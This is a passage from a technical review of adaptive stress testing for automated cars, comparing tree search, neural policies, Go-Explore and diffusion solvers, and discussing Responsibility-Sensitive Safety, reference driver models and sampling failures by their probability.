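|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting at 2 m | 491 million | 4.91 million | 800,000 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting at 4 m | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

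By the reported figures, the neural policy needed 0.16% as many calls as tree search with one pedestrian at 2 m, 0.06% with two pedestrians, and 43% with one pedestrian at 4 m. The paper states that the policy needed less than 1% as many calls, which is not true of the 4 m case.

For tree search, Koren and colleagues also averaged the calls over 100 runs and reported that average multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. Repeating tree search is sensible because it is random, but training a neural network is random too, and the paper describes no such multiplication for the network. Without the factor of 100, the neural policy used about a sixth as many calls as tree search with one pedestrian at 2 m and a sixteenth as many with two pedestrians, but 43 times as many at 4 m.

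A second difference in the counting favours tree search, whose count stops at the first collision in a rollout, while the network's count continues until training has converged. This explains much of the result at 4 m, where a collision needs so little disturbance that almost any search soon finds one. The network presumably spent most of its 800,000 calls on finding a more likely collision. In the other two layouts, the network reached a refined collision with fewer calls than tree search needed for its first one, so its advantage there is probably real. A fairer test would count the calls each solver needs to reach the same score.

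The two solvers also used different information. The network received the pedestrians' relative positions and velocities from inside the simulator, whereas tree search used only its own seeds and the rewards.

### Leftover noise in tree search

The neural policy scored better than tree search in all three layouts, and Koren and colleagues attribute much of the difference to sensor noise. In these layouts, the collision depends far more on the pedestrian's movement than on measurement errors, so the best sequence has almost no noise. Tree search left small errors throughout the run, and each one lowered its score.

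The cause is that one seed sets all six numbers for a pedestrian at once. If the simulator draws them from the likelihood model, as in the aircraft work, their combined Mahalanobis distance M averages about 2.35, which lowers the 2018 reward by about 1.2 points per step. The errors may be only 10 or 20 centimetres, but over 50 steps such draws would reduce it by about 60 points. Only about one draw in 3,400 has an M below 0.5. The 23 seeds tried at a node are unlikely to include one, and the last part of the run, beyond the tree, is entirely random.

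To show the effect of the noise, Koren and colleagues recalculated tree search's scores as if the noise had been zero. This change accounts for 60 of the 69 points separating the solvers with one pedestrian at 2 m, 23 of 36 at 4 m, and 57 of 109 with two pedestrians. The recalculation changed only the scores. With perfect measurements, the car might have braked earlier and missed the pedestrian, so the corrected scores may not represent collisions.

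Most of the remaining difference comes from the pedestrians' movements. From 2 m, tree search had the pedestrian nearly stop and then turn sharply into the car, while the neural policy found a smoother path. With two pedestrians, one seed sets twelve numbers, so tree search cannot keep a good movement for one person while redrawing the other's. Under tree search, the pedestrian the car did not hit held course for a while and then accelerated hard across the road, which lowered the score. Under the neural policy, that pedestrian turned slightly and then walked on at a nearly constant velocity.

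### A recurrent policy for many starting conditions

The 2018 network needed access to the simulator's internal state, and it learned to cause a collision from only one starting condition. A car that starts 40 m from the crosswalk may fail differently from one that starts 30 m away, so a tester would have to train a new network for each case. Koren and Kochenderfer addressed both limitations in 2019 with a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next.

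The network uses long short-term memory (LSTM), a design that learns what to keep in memory and what to discard. Its input at each step is the disturbance it chose at the previous step. As with the seeds in tree search, the past choices are enough to identify the current state, so the network can build a summary of the situation in memory without reading the simulator's state.

Koren and Kochenderfer trained one version of the network from a single starting condition and another for the whole range. At every step, the general version also receives the starting condition (the pedestrian's two position coordinates, the car's distance, and the speeds of both). Each of its training runs begins from a randomly drawn start, so it can use what it learns about a car 35 m away when the car is 36 m away.

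To compare the solvers, the researchers divided the range of each of the five starting variables in half, giving 2⁵ = 32 regions. For each region, they ran a new tree search and trained new copies of the two single-start networks, starting from the region's centre. They trained the general network only once and tested it in two ways.

| Solver | Starts tested in each region | Collisions found, out of 32 | Average score of collisions | Best score |
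|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Centre | 21 | −192.9 | −145.8 |
| Feed-forward network, single start | Centre | 29 | −229.8 | −139.4 |
| Recurrent network, single start | Centre | 30 | −236.3 | −125.5 |
| General recurrent network | Centre | 25 | −148.5 | −98.9 |
| General recurrent network | Many sampled starts, best one kept | 32 | −133.9 | −91.7 |

The general network's result of 32 out of 32 is not directly comparable with tree search's 21. The other solvers had to cause a collision from one fixed point in each region, whereas the general network could start from many points in the region, and Koren and Kochenderfer kept the best result. If it is difficult to cause a collision from the centre of a region, there may be an easier starting point nearby, and the reward does not penalize choosing it.

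At the centre points alone, the general network found 25 collisions, more than tree search but fewer than either single-start network. The single-start recurrent network found collisions at 30 of the same points, so the general network missed a reachable collision at at least five of them. A tester relying only on the general network would have wrongly concluded that the car was safe from those starts.

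The average scores are also hard to compare because they cover only the collisions each solver found. Tree search has a better average than the single-start networks, possibly because it missed the difficult cases, where any collision would have scored badly. The best score at the centre points is more informative. The general network reached −98.9 there, compared with −125.5 for the best of the other solvers, even though it had not trained specifically on those points.

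The general network's main advantage is that it needs only one training run. The other solvers would need 243 separate runs if each variable were divided into three parts instead of two, and 100,000 if it were divided into ten. The general network improved little after about 100 updates. That is either 5 million or 50 million simulation steps, because the paper gives a batch size of 500,000 steps but also says that a batch holds 1,000 runs of at most 50 steps. A tester could use the general network to survey the range and then run a single-start solver wherever the network finds no collisions.

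### What happens without the distance hint

All of these results relied on a penalty in the crossing test's reward, which guides the search by growing with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. That distance is easy to measure at a crosswalk, but for other failures, such as a prediction module misjudging a cyclist's intentions, a tester may not know how to measure how close the system came to failing.

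Without the hint, the scores of runs with no collision differ only in the penalty for disturbances, so the reward favours runs in which the pedestrian does nothing unusual. This is especially bad for a neural policy that has not yet found a collision, because the smallest disturbances have the highest advantage. Each update makes the policy's disturbances smaller and a collision less likely in the next batch. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a hard-exploration problem, because the rewards do not help the search find the goal.

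*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* tested this on three versions of the crossing. The Go-Explore algorithm had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player has to complete long sequences of actions before receiving any points. The study's neural solver was a recurrent network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO that also limits how far the policy can change in one update.

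| Crossing | Distance hint | Pedestrian's start | Simulation steps | Neural policy | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 4 m | 50 of 0.1 s | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Medium | No | 6 m | 50 of 0.1 s | None found | Collision | Collision |
| Hard | No | 6 m | 100 of 0.05 s | None found | None found | Collision |

Go-Explore records the points it has reached in a pool of cells. To keep the simulator a black box, the study identifies each cell by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. Each cell also stores the full list of disturbances that led to it. At the start of a run, the algorithm picks a cell at random, favouring cells with high estimated returns and cells it has rarely visited. It replays the stored disturbances to return to that point, then explores from there with random ones. It adds any new cells it reaches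 to the pool. If the run reaches a known cell with a better score or by a shorter route, the new route replaces the old one.

Returning before exploring helps because random disturbances tend to cancel out. If each acceleration is uniform between −1 and 1 m/s², the limits in the AST Toolbox, the standard deviation of the pedestrian's displacement after five seconds is about 1.2 m with 50 steps. With 100 shorter steps it is about 0.8 m, because there are twice as many independent pushes, each lasting half as long. A random run is therefore less likely to move the pedestrian far enough in the hard crossing. Tree search also returns to earlier points, but it adds only one node per run, so its tree grows slowly and most of a long run remains random. Go-Explore can store a cell at every step of a run, so it can restart from a point near the end of a run that went well.

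The method worked here, although the rounding makes the cells rather crude. A pedestrian in the road and one still on the pavement share a cell if the step number and the latest disturbance match, and the algorithm then keeps only one of the two histories.

Go-Explore was better at finding a collision than at finding a likely one. On the easy crossing, a pedestrian who walks steadily is already hit, and the best possible score is zero. Go-Explore still scored worst of the three solvers there, and the neural policy scored best. On the medium crossing, tree search found a likelier collision than Go-Explore. The study then found likelier collisions with a second stage of training, the backward algorithm.

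These results do not isolate the effect of the hint. The medium crossing has no hint, but the pedestrian also starts 2 m further away than in the easy crossing, and an undisturbed walk from there no longer causes a collision. Running the medium crossing with and without the hint would have separated the two effects.

The budget was also small, at 100 iterations per solver with a batch size of 500. If the batch size counts simulation steps, as it did in 2019, each solver had 50,000 steps, one-sixteenth of what the neural policy used on the single-pedestrian layouts in 2018. Koren and colleagues found then that batches smaller than 4,000 made training too erratic. The neural policy failed on the medium and hard crossings, as expected without the hint, but with batches this small it might have struggled even with one. The study supports the narrower conclusion that Go-Explore needs less computation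 than the other two solvers to find a first collision on a long run without a hint.

### Solvers in recent work

No single solver has replaced the others, and tree search remains common, particularly where the solver chooses from a short list of disturbances. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test language models that choose manoeuvres for a car on a simulated highway. The solver has nine possible actions, such as removing a sensor reading from the prompt, adding noise to the readings or changing the order of the details. These combine into 240 prompt settings. Trying all of them in 20 traffic situations, with five answers each, would take 24,000 calls to the language model, so a selective search is worthwhile. With only nine actions, the solver can also try the same action many times,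 which is difficult with random seeds.

Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, steer one vehicle through simulated traffic on real Hong Kong street maps. Their simulator, SUMO, can save and restore its state, so the search need not replay each run from the beginning. Early on, they add the usual bonus for untried actions. Deeper in the tree, or once they have visited a node and its branches often enough, they subtract the bonus instead, which favours actions that have proved reliable. The search produced collisions in 85% of its episodes, compared with none when the vehicle followed its normal driving model. They keep the driving realistic by penalising harsh acceleration, sharp turns and similar behaviour, not by using a likelihood model, so an engineer can't use their scores to judge which of two collisions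 is more probable.

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), a recurrent network trained with PPO steers several ships to cause a collision with a vessel under test. The simulator combines compiled components that expose only some of their state, so the network has to infer the rest from its past observations and actions. The trained policy remained effective after the researchers replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. If this carries over to cars, a tester would not have to train a new policy for every software release.

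A newer approach trains a model to generate failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a finished sample over many small steps. Each sample is a sequence of 23 sets of sensor errors for a car crossing an intersection. The simulator measures how close each sequence brings the car to another vehicle, and the model trains on the sequences that bring it closest. Like the general recurrent network, the model accepts any starting condition.

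They compared the diffusion model with random sampling and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian distribution to the most dangerous samples. When the other vehicle came from the same road as the car, random sampling needed 707 million simulations to find 1,028 collisions. About 21% of the diffusion model's samples caused a collision, while the cross-entropy method found none. The diffusion model's advantage was much smaller when the other vehicle came from the opposite direction, where 0.48% of its samples caused a collision. That was about six times the random rate but below the cross-entropy method's 1.3%. Training took between 16 and 90 hours on one older graphics card, depending on the other vehicle's direction.

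The sensor noise in this test is extreme because the researchers raised it to get enough collisions for the comparison. Taken at face value, its standard deviation is about 2.6 distance units, in a simulator where a lane is 0.04 units wide and the car starts at most 0.65 units from the intersection. A car gets almost no useful information from such a sensor, so the experiment is useful for comparing solvers but shows little about how a real car would fail.

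## Collisions the car could have avoided: responsibility and variety in the failure definition

A collision in the crossing test is not always the car's fault. After their 2018 experiments, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in two of the three layouts, the one with a single pedestrian starting at 2 m and the one with two pedestrians. In both, the solvers moved a pedestrian into the road and then toward the car. The layout with a pedestrian starting at 4 m exposed a real fault in the modified IDM, which ignores anyone not yet in the road. Koren and colleagues suggested making the car watch the area beyond the kerb.

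The solvers treated all these collisions alike because any collision counted as a failure. An engineer who fixed the kerb problem and reran the test could find the other two collisions again, almost unchanged.

A stopped car is especially easy to hit. To be hit by a moving car, a pedestrian has to reach its path at the right moment, but a pedestrian can drift into a stationary car with a few small accelerations that lower the score only slightly. Careful driving makes this easier for the solver, because a car that brakes early for pedestrians spends more of the run standing still near them. To get more useful failures, a tester needs a definition of failure that depends on what the car did before the collision.

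### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

AST researchers borrowed the definition from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. They point out that no car can guarantee that it will avoid every crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if the drivers around it decide to hit it. RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash and that it compensates for reasonable mistakes by others.

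The model starts with a safe distance. Suppose one car follows another and the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. Then it brakes at some minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the two do not touch:

$$d = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\,\right]_+$$

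Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, a is the greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the braking the rear car must be able to apply, and b_max is the hardest braking it must expect from the front vehicle. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping.

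At the crossing, the pedestrian takes the place of the front vehicle and has no speed along the road, so the last term is zero. Corso, Du and colleagues set the acceleration to 0.1g (0.98 m/s²), the required braking to 0.7g (6.86 m/s²), and the response time to zero, because their simulated car has no built-in delay. For a car at 11.17 m/s, the safe distance is then 11.17²/(2 × 6.86), or about 9.1 m. With a response time of one second, the car would cover 11.17 + 0.49 m and reach 12.15 m/s before braking, then need another 10.8 m to stop, so the safe distance would be about 22.4 m.

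RSS calculates the safe lateral distance in a similar way. With the lateral braking of 0.05g that Corso, Du and colleagues chose, a pedestrian walking toward the car's path at 1.4 m/s needs 1.4²/(2 × 0.49), or 2.0 m, to stop. A shorter lateral distance is unsafe. A situation is dangerous only when the distances along and across the road are both unsafe, since two road users must be close in both directions to collide.

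The car's proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a pedestrian is already close to the car's path when the car comes within 9.1 m, the car has to brake at 0.7g or harder once the response time has passed. If the car is already within 9.1 m when the pedestrian comes too close from the side, the car only has to avoid moving sideways toward the pedestrian. A road user who fails to respond properly before a collision is responsible for it.

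Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that there are no collisions if everyone responds properly. A collision can only follow a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation starts from a safe one. The safe distances are long enough that proper responses, starting when the situation becomes dangerous, either restore safety or bring the road users to a stop before they touch. So if two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them must have broken the rules.

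### Rewarding improper driving

Corso, Du and colleagues built these rules into the AST reward. They classified the car's behaviour as proper or improper at every time step and calculated f, the share of improper steps in the run. A collision now counts as a failure only if f exceeds a threshold that the tester sets. The reward still penalises unusual disturbances by their Mahalanobis distance M, but the solver no longer gets the collision reward when a pedestrian walks into a properly stopped car.

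They also replaced the distance between the car and the pedestrian with f in the penalty for runs without a failure, on the assumption that a run with more improper driving is closer to a collision caused by the car. (The printed formula makes the penalty larger when f is larger, which is the opposite of what they describe, so the sign is presumably a misprint.) This gives the solver much less guidance than the distance does, because driving counts as improper only when a collision is already near, so f is zero for most early runs. If the penalty kept its old weight, going from no improper steps to all of them would change it by 1,000 points, as much as a single metre of distance did before.

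To test the new reward, they trained one TRPO policy with the ordinary reward and another with the RSS version, both on a crossing with one pedestrian. They drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each policy and kept the ones that ended in a collision. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions from the ordinary policy. With the RSS policy, the car drove improperly at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them.

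They describe one collision from each policy. Under the ordinary reward, the car slowed as the pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. The car responded properly, because the danger came from the side and the car held its line. Under the RSS reward, the pedestrian walked out in front of the car, and the car did not stop because measurement errors hid the danger.

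The modified IDM could hardly have produced that second collision without measurement errors. Inside the RSS safe distance, it brakes at its maximum for anyone it detects in the road, which is more than RSS requires. The car responds improperly only if it treats the road as empty, because of measurement errors or the kerb rule. The chosen parameters should also expose the kerb fault. For a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane, someone approaching at 1.4 m/s is dangerously close from the side about a second before stepping off the kerb.

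The example also shows that RSS judged the car by the pedestrian's true position, even though the car's own measurements gave it nothing to respond to. Using the true position is sensible for a complete driving system, since the pedestrian gets hit whatever the car measured, but an engineer still has to find out whether the fault lies in the sensor, the tracker or the planner. In this study the solver could add up to a metre of error to a measured position at every step. A fault that needs such errors many times in a row is much less urgent than one that needs a single ordinary error.

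The share of improper steps, f, is a rather awkward measure of fault because it depends on when the simulation starts. If a car drives at 11.17 m/s toward a pedestrian in its path and never brakes, it behaves improperly for about 0.6 seconds, from 9.1 m away until it enters the collision zone at 2.5 m. If the car starts 35 m from the crosswalk, f is about 20%, and if it starts at 20 m, f is about 38%. With a threshold of 25%, the car would be at fault only in the second case, although it makes the same mistake in both. Measuring fault by the number of improper seconds, or by how much proper braking would have reduced the impact speed, would avoid this problem.

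### Rewarding different failures

A search that keeps finding the same collision is a separate problem. Even if the car is at fault every time, 25 versions of one mistake are little more useful than one. Corso, Du and colleagues addressed this with a second reward, which gives the solver a bonus for each failure that differs from those it has already found.

To measure the difference, they cut each path into the same number of segments, n, and replaced each segment with its centre. If c₁, …, cₙ are the centres for one path and c′₁, …, c′ₙ the centres for another, the dissimilarity is the average distance between matching points:

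$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert c_i - c'_i\rVert$$

A failure then scores γ times its average dissimilarity to the best failures found so far, instead of zero, so the search no longer targets only the most likely failure. The tester chooses γ, which sets how much likelihood the solver may give up for novelty. With γ at 20, for example, a path that lies 5 m from the earlier ones on average would score 100, enough to offset a total M of 100.

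The measure compares the road users' paths and largely ignores their speeds. If two cars follow the same path at steady speeds of 11 m/s and 5 m/s, the centres of their segments coincide and D is zero, although a pedestrian would be far more likely to survive the slower impact.

The test for this reward had two cars and two pedestrians. The first car started 20 m before the crosswalk at 11.1 m/s, and the second started 17 m behind it at 12.5 m/s. The pedestrians started 3 m from the lane's centre, one on each side, and walked inward at 0.5 m/s. A failure occurred when the first car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car. Tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned up to 25 failures.

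| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the first car | 25 | 15 |
| First car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the ordinary reward, the first car always stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then approached it. The dissimilarity reward found two kinds of failure that the ordinary search had missed, and both point to possible weaknesses in the cars. But they account for only 10 of the 25 failures, because the bonus depends on where people and cars go, not on fault. The search still earns the bonus when a pedestrian approaches a stopped car from a new angle.

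These counts come from a single comparison between two randomised searches, so another run might divide the failures differently. The researchers also capped the total at 25, so the table shows the mix of failures, not how often the cars fail. The researchers left combining the two rewards to future work. A combined version would be more useful than either alone, because the RSS condition would discard the 15 collisions in which the car behaved well, and the bonus would stop the search from replacing them with duplicates.

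Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also added knowledge about driving to the reward. They used tree search on a crosswalk scenario with a vehicle and pedestrians, and found more varied and relevant failures than ordinary AST did. Both had worked on the study with Corso, so their paper develops the same idea further and is not an independent confirmation.

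### Situations with no acceptable action

RSS lets a tester discard situations in which the car had no good option left. Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, proposed searching for such situations instead. They argue that engineers will struggle to settle what a car should do in a moral dilemma, and would do better to keep it out of one.

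Slides on the work by Reuel (2022), *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, define the failure event as an ethical dilemma. The tester writes a set of ethical rules, such as not harming people, and an action is unethical if it breaks any of them. The car is in a dilemma when every action open to it is unethical, and AST searches for the most likely path to a dilemma.

If a child runs out 5 m ahead of a car passing a row of parked vans, with a cyclist on one side of the car and an oncoming car on the other, every choice may hurt someone. The path that led there could still be informative if it showed that the car was passing the vans at full speed, because slowing down earlier would have left it with a harmless option.

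The slides only propose a toy simulator and report no results. Reuel says the method still lacks simulators for ethical decisions, precise rules for each context, and a way to count the later effects of an action, since it considers only the immediate decision. The definition also treats all rules alike. If one rule forbids crossing a solid line and another forbids hitting people, a car that can save a pedestrian by crossing the line counts as being in a dilemma, even though hardly anyone would hesitate to cross it.

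Agreeing on the rules is difficult. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that ethical preferences differ between people and between countries, and uses metamorphic testing, which compares a system's behaviour in two related situations. The tester only has to know how the two behaviours should relate, not what the correct behaviour is in either situation.

### How far the result depends on the parameters

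In the RSS version of AST, a few parameters determine which collisions count, and the response time has the largest effect. The table shows the results of the safe-distance formula for the crossing car and for the second car in the two-car test, using the accelerations that Corso, Du and colleagues used.

| Response time | Safe distance, crossing car to pedestrian | Safe distance, second car to first |
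|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9.1 m | 2.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 15.6 m | 9.7 m |
| 1 s | 22.4 m | 17.3 m |

The second car starts 17 m behind the first, about seven times the distance it needs if its response time is zero. If its response time is one second, the cars are already too close when the simulation begins, even before subtracting their length. Whether the same following distance counts as generous or dangerous therefore depends on the response time the tester picks, which is why Corso, Du and colleagues warn industrial users to choose the parameters carefully.

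A longer response time lengthens the safe distance but also gives the car more time before it has to brake, and these effects partly offset each other. At 11.17 m/s with a response time of one second, the crossing car enters the dangerous zone at 22.4 m and may keep going until it is about 11 m away. With no response time, it has to brake at 9.1 m. The one-second response time therefore adds about 13 m to the safe distance, but the car may travel about 11 m of that before braking.

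Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because setting them means deciding what drivers may assume about each other. If drivers must expect the car in front to brake arbitrarily hard, they have to treat it as a stationary object, and normal traffic becomes impossible. If the assumed braking is too gentle, a real emergency stop falls outside the model and the proof no longer applies.

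*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. For the crossing car, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 1.3 m to the safe distance, so a slow connection soon becomes a safety problem. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) examines the definitions formally and finds that, when each car receives the other's position late, the two can place the start of the danger at different times. Some accidents may therefore have no single moment from which to assign responsibility.

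Corso, Du and colleagues also used only the RSS rules on keeping distance along and across the road. They left out the rule that a road user who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. This may matter for the pedestrian who walked into the side of the passing car. The rules they kept required the car only to hold its line, but the full model would have required it to brake harder if that would have let the pedestrian pass in front without causing another crash.

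### What a careful driver would have avoided

Even the full model allows some driving that a careful person would avoid. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a red light at a zebra crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop. The model also lets a car assume that nobody hidden behind a parked vehicle will rush into the road. The assumed top speed of a hidden person can depend on the place, so a regulator could demand more caution near a school, but somebody has to choose these speeds in advance.

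A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 raised this question for a real car. An empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo wrote in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Axios reported in *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) that the child had minor injuries.

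Waymo defended the car by citing a computer model in which a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation and noted that it was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency planned to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026).

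Waymo's comparison puts a human driver in the same situation, so it tests how well the car reacted once the child appeared. NHTSA is also asking whether 17 mph was too fast before that. Judging by the published speeds, which are approximate, a car going only 1 or 2 mph slower would probably not have touched the child. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance could have stopped in that distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph.

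*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes a driver model that Waymo uses for such comparisons. The model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. No real driver is always in that state. Its response time comes from data on human drivers and is shorter when the danger develops faster. The comparison uses whichever of braking, swerving left or swerving right works best, an advantage a person deciding in the moment would not have. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, a NIEON driver in the responding role reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

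Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar scenarios. For scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, it compares the car against a faster version of NIEON. The collision count excludes impacts that happen while the car is stationary. In the two-car crossing test, that rule alone would remove the collisions with a stopped car that filled the ordinary search's results, with no need for RSS calculations.

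These tests cover only conflicts that someone else starts and that call for an urgent reaction, and they do not weight scenarios by how often they occur. Passing them is good evidence that a car reacts quickly and effectively, but not that it drives at a sensible speed outside a school. Waymo relies on other methods to assess what these tests leave out, including simulated driving on recorded routes.

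Regulators also use a reference driver. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for automated lane-keeping systems, forbids the system to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation uses models of human drivers to set its benchmarks in three types of scenario. The study questions the simplified form of these scenarios and compares the driver models' performance in them with their performance in the underlying recorded traffic situations.

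A yes-or-no test of whether a collision was preventable also doesn't show how close the case was. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead calculates the probability that a skilled and attentive driver would crash in a given scenario. A collision that such a driver avoids 95 times in 100 is then a much clearer fault than one the driver avoids half the time. Under this method, a collision is foreseeable if the scenario is likely enough in real life. AST's likelihood model measures something similar.

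Other researchers want the reference driver to be cautious as well as quick. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, calls for a model that detects a risk early enough to avoid a violent reaction and can use every available manoeuvre if an emergency still occurs. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists ten qualities of a careful and competent driver, including anticipation, patience and caution, and proposes setting the pass marks from data on very good driving. These qualities are harder to express as a formula than a braking distance. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises both RSS and the existing careful-driver models for following fixed rules and handling only one to three road users at a time. It proposes learning the benchmark from large amounts of recorded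 human driving.

Any of these drivers could supply the failure definition for AST. Whenever the solver found a collision, the simulator would repeat the run with the same disturbances and the reference driver in the car's place, and count the collision as a failure only if the reference driver avoided it. This would add little computation, since only collisions need a second run. The tester would have to choose when the reference driver takes over. If it takes over when the pedestrian steps out, the search will find collisions caused by slow reactions. If it drives from the start and can choose its own speed, the search can also find collisions caused by approaching too fast.

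## Turning and multi-vehicle traffic: from one likely failure to the whole range

Even after deciding which collisions count as failures, a tester has only one collision, or a handful if the reward favours dissimilar ones. An engineer also needs to know what other kinds of failure exist and how often the car would fail overall. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tried to recover the whole range of failures, each in proportion to its probability. They tested their method on an unprotected left turn, where no traffic light holds back the other cars.

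### The left turn and its seven disturbances

The car under test approaches a T-junction from the side road and turns left onto a two-lane through road. Vehicles on the through road may go straight or turn off. They have right of way over vehicles joining the road, and a vehicle turning right has priority over one turning left.

Every vehicle follows a modified IDM with a desired speed of 29 m/s (65 mph). A vehicle without right of way also estimates when each other vehicle will enter and leave the junction. If any of those times conflict with its own crossing, it brakes as though a stationary car stood at the junction. The estimate uses the other vehicles' current speeds and turn signals, so it will be wrong if one of them speeds up or signals misleadingly.

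The car's measurements are perfect in this test. The disturbances affect only the other drivers, at steps of 0.18 seconds:

| Disturbance | Change to the driver's normal behaviour | Probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.976 |
| Medium slowdown | −1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major slowdown | −3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Medium speed-up | +1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major speed-up | +3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Toggle signal | Turn signal switches on or off | 0.001 |
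| Toggle intention | Driver changes plan about whether to turn | 0.001 |

At these rates, a driver switches the turn signal for no reason about once every three minutes. Corso and colleagues chose the rates without driving data, making larger disturbances rarer. Because the list of disturbances is finite, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of each sequence, whereas the Gaussian model in the crossing test gives only a density.

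### Why the most likely failure is not enough

Suppose that a run lasts ten steps and the car crashes whenever the other driver makes a major speed-up in any of the first five. The most likely failure has one major speed-up and nine undisturbed steps, with a probability of 0.001 × 0.976⁹, or about 0.0008. The probability of at least one major speed-up in the first five steps is about 0.005, roughly six times as high, because it covers all five possible moments and includes runs with harmless disturbances at other steps.

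The most likely failure also leaves out other faults. A crash caused by a misleading turn signal would be about as likely as one caused by the speed-up, but a solver that has already found the speed-up gains nothing by looking for the other crash.

Corso and colleagues therefore aimed for the distribution over failures. For a sequence of states and disturbances τ that ends in a failure, it is

$$f(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{P(\text{failure})}$$

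and for every other sequence it is zero. A tester would get the same distribution by running random simulations for long enough and keeping only the failures.

### Drawing failures in proportion to their probability

The method depends on v(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in a failure:

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended safely} \\ \sum_x p(x\mid s)\,v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

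Here s′ is the state that follows s after disturbance x. Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards. States one step before a collision get their values from the collision, states two steps before it get theirs from those, and so on. Once v is known, the solver draws each disturbance with probability

$$\pi(x\mid s) = \frac{p(x\mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)}$$

This rule raises the probability of a disturbance that makes a failure likelier and lowers that of one that makes it less likely. For example, suppose that only three of the seven disturbances leave any chance of a collision:

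| Disturbance | p(x \| s) | v(s′) | Product | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.0001 | 0.0000976 | 12% |
| Medium speed-up | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 25% |
| Major speed-up | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 63% |
| Any other | 0.013 in total | 0 | 0 | 0% |

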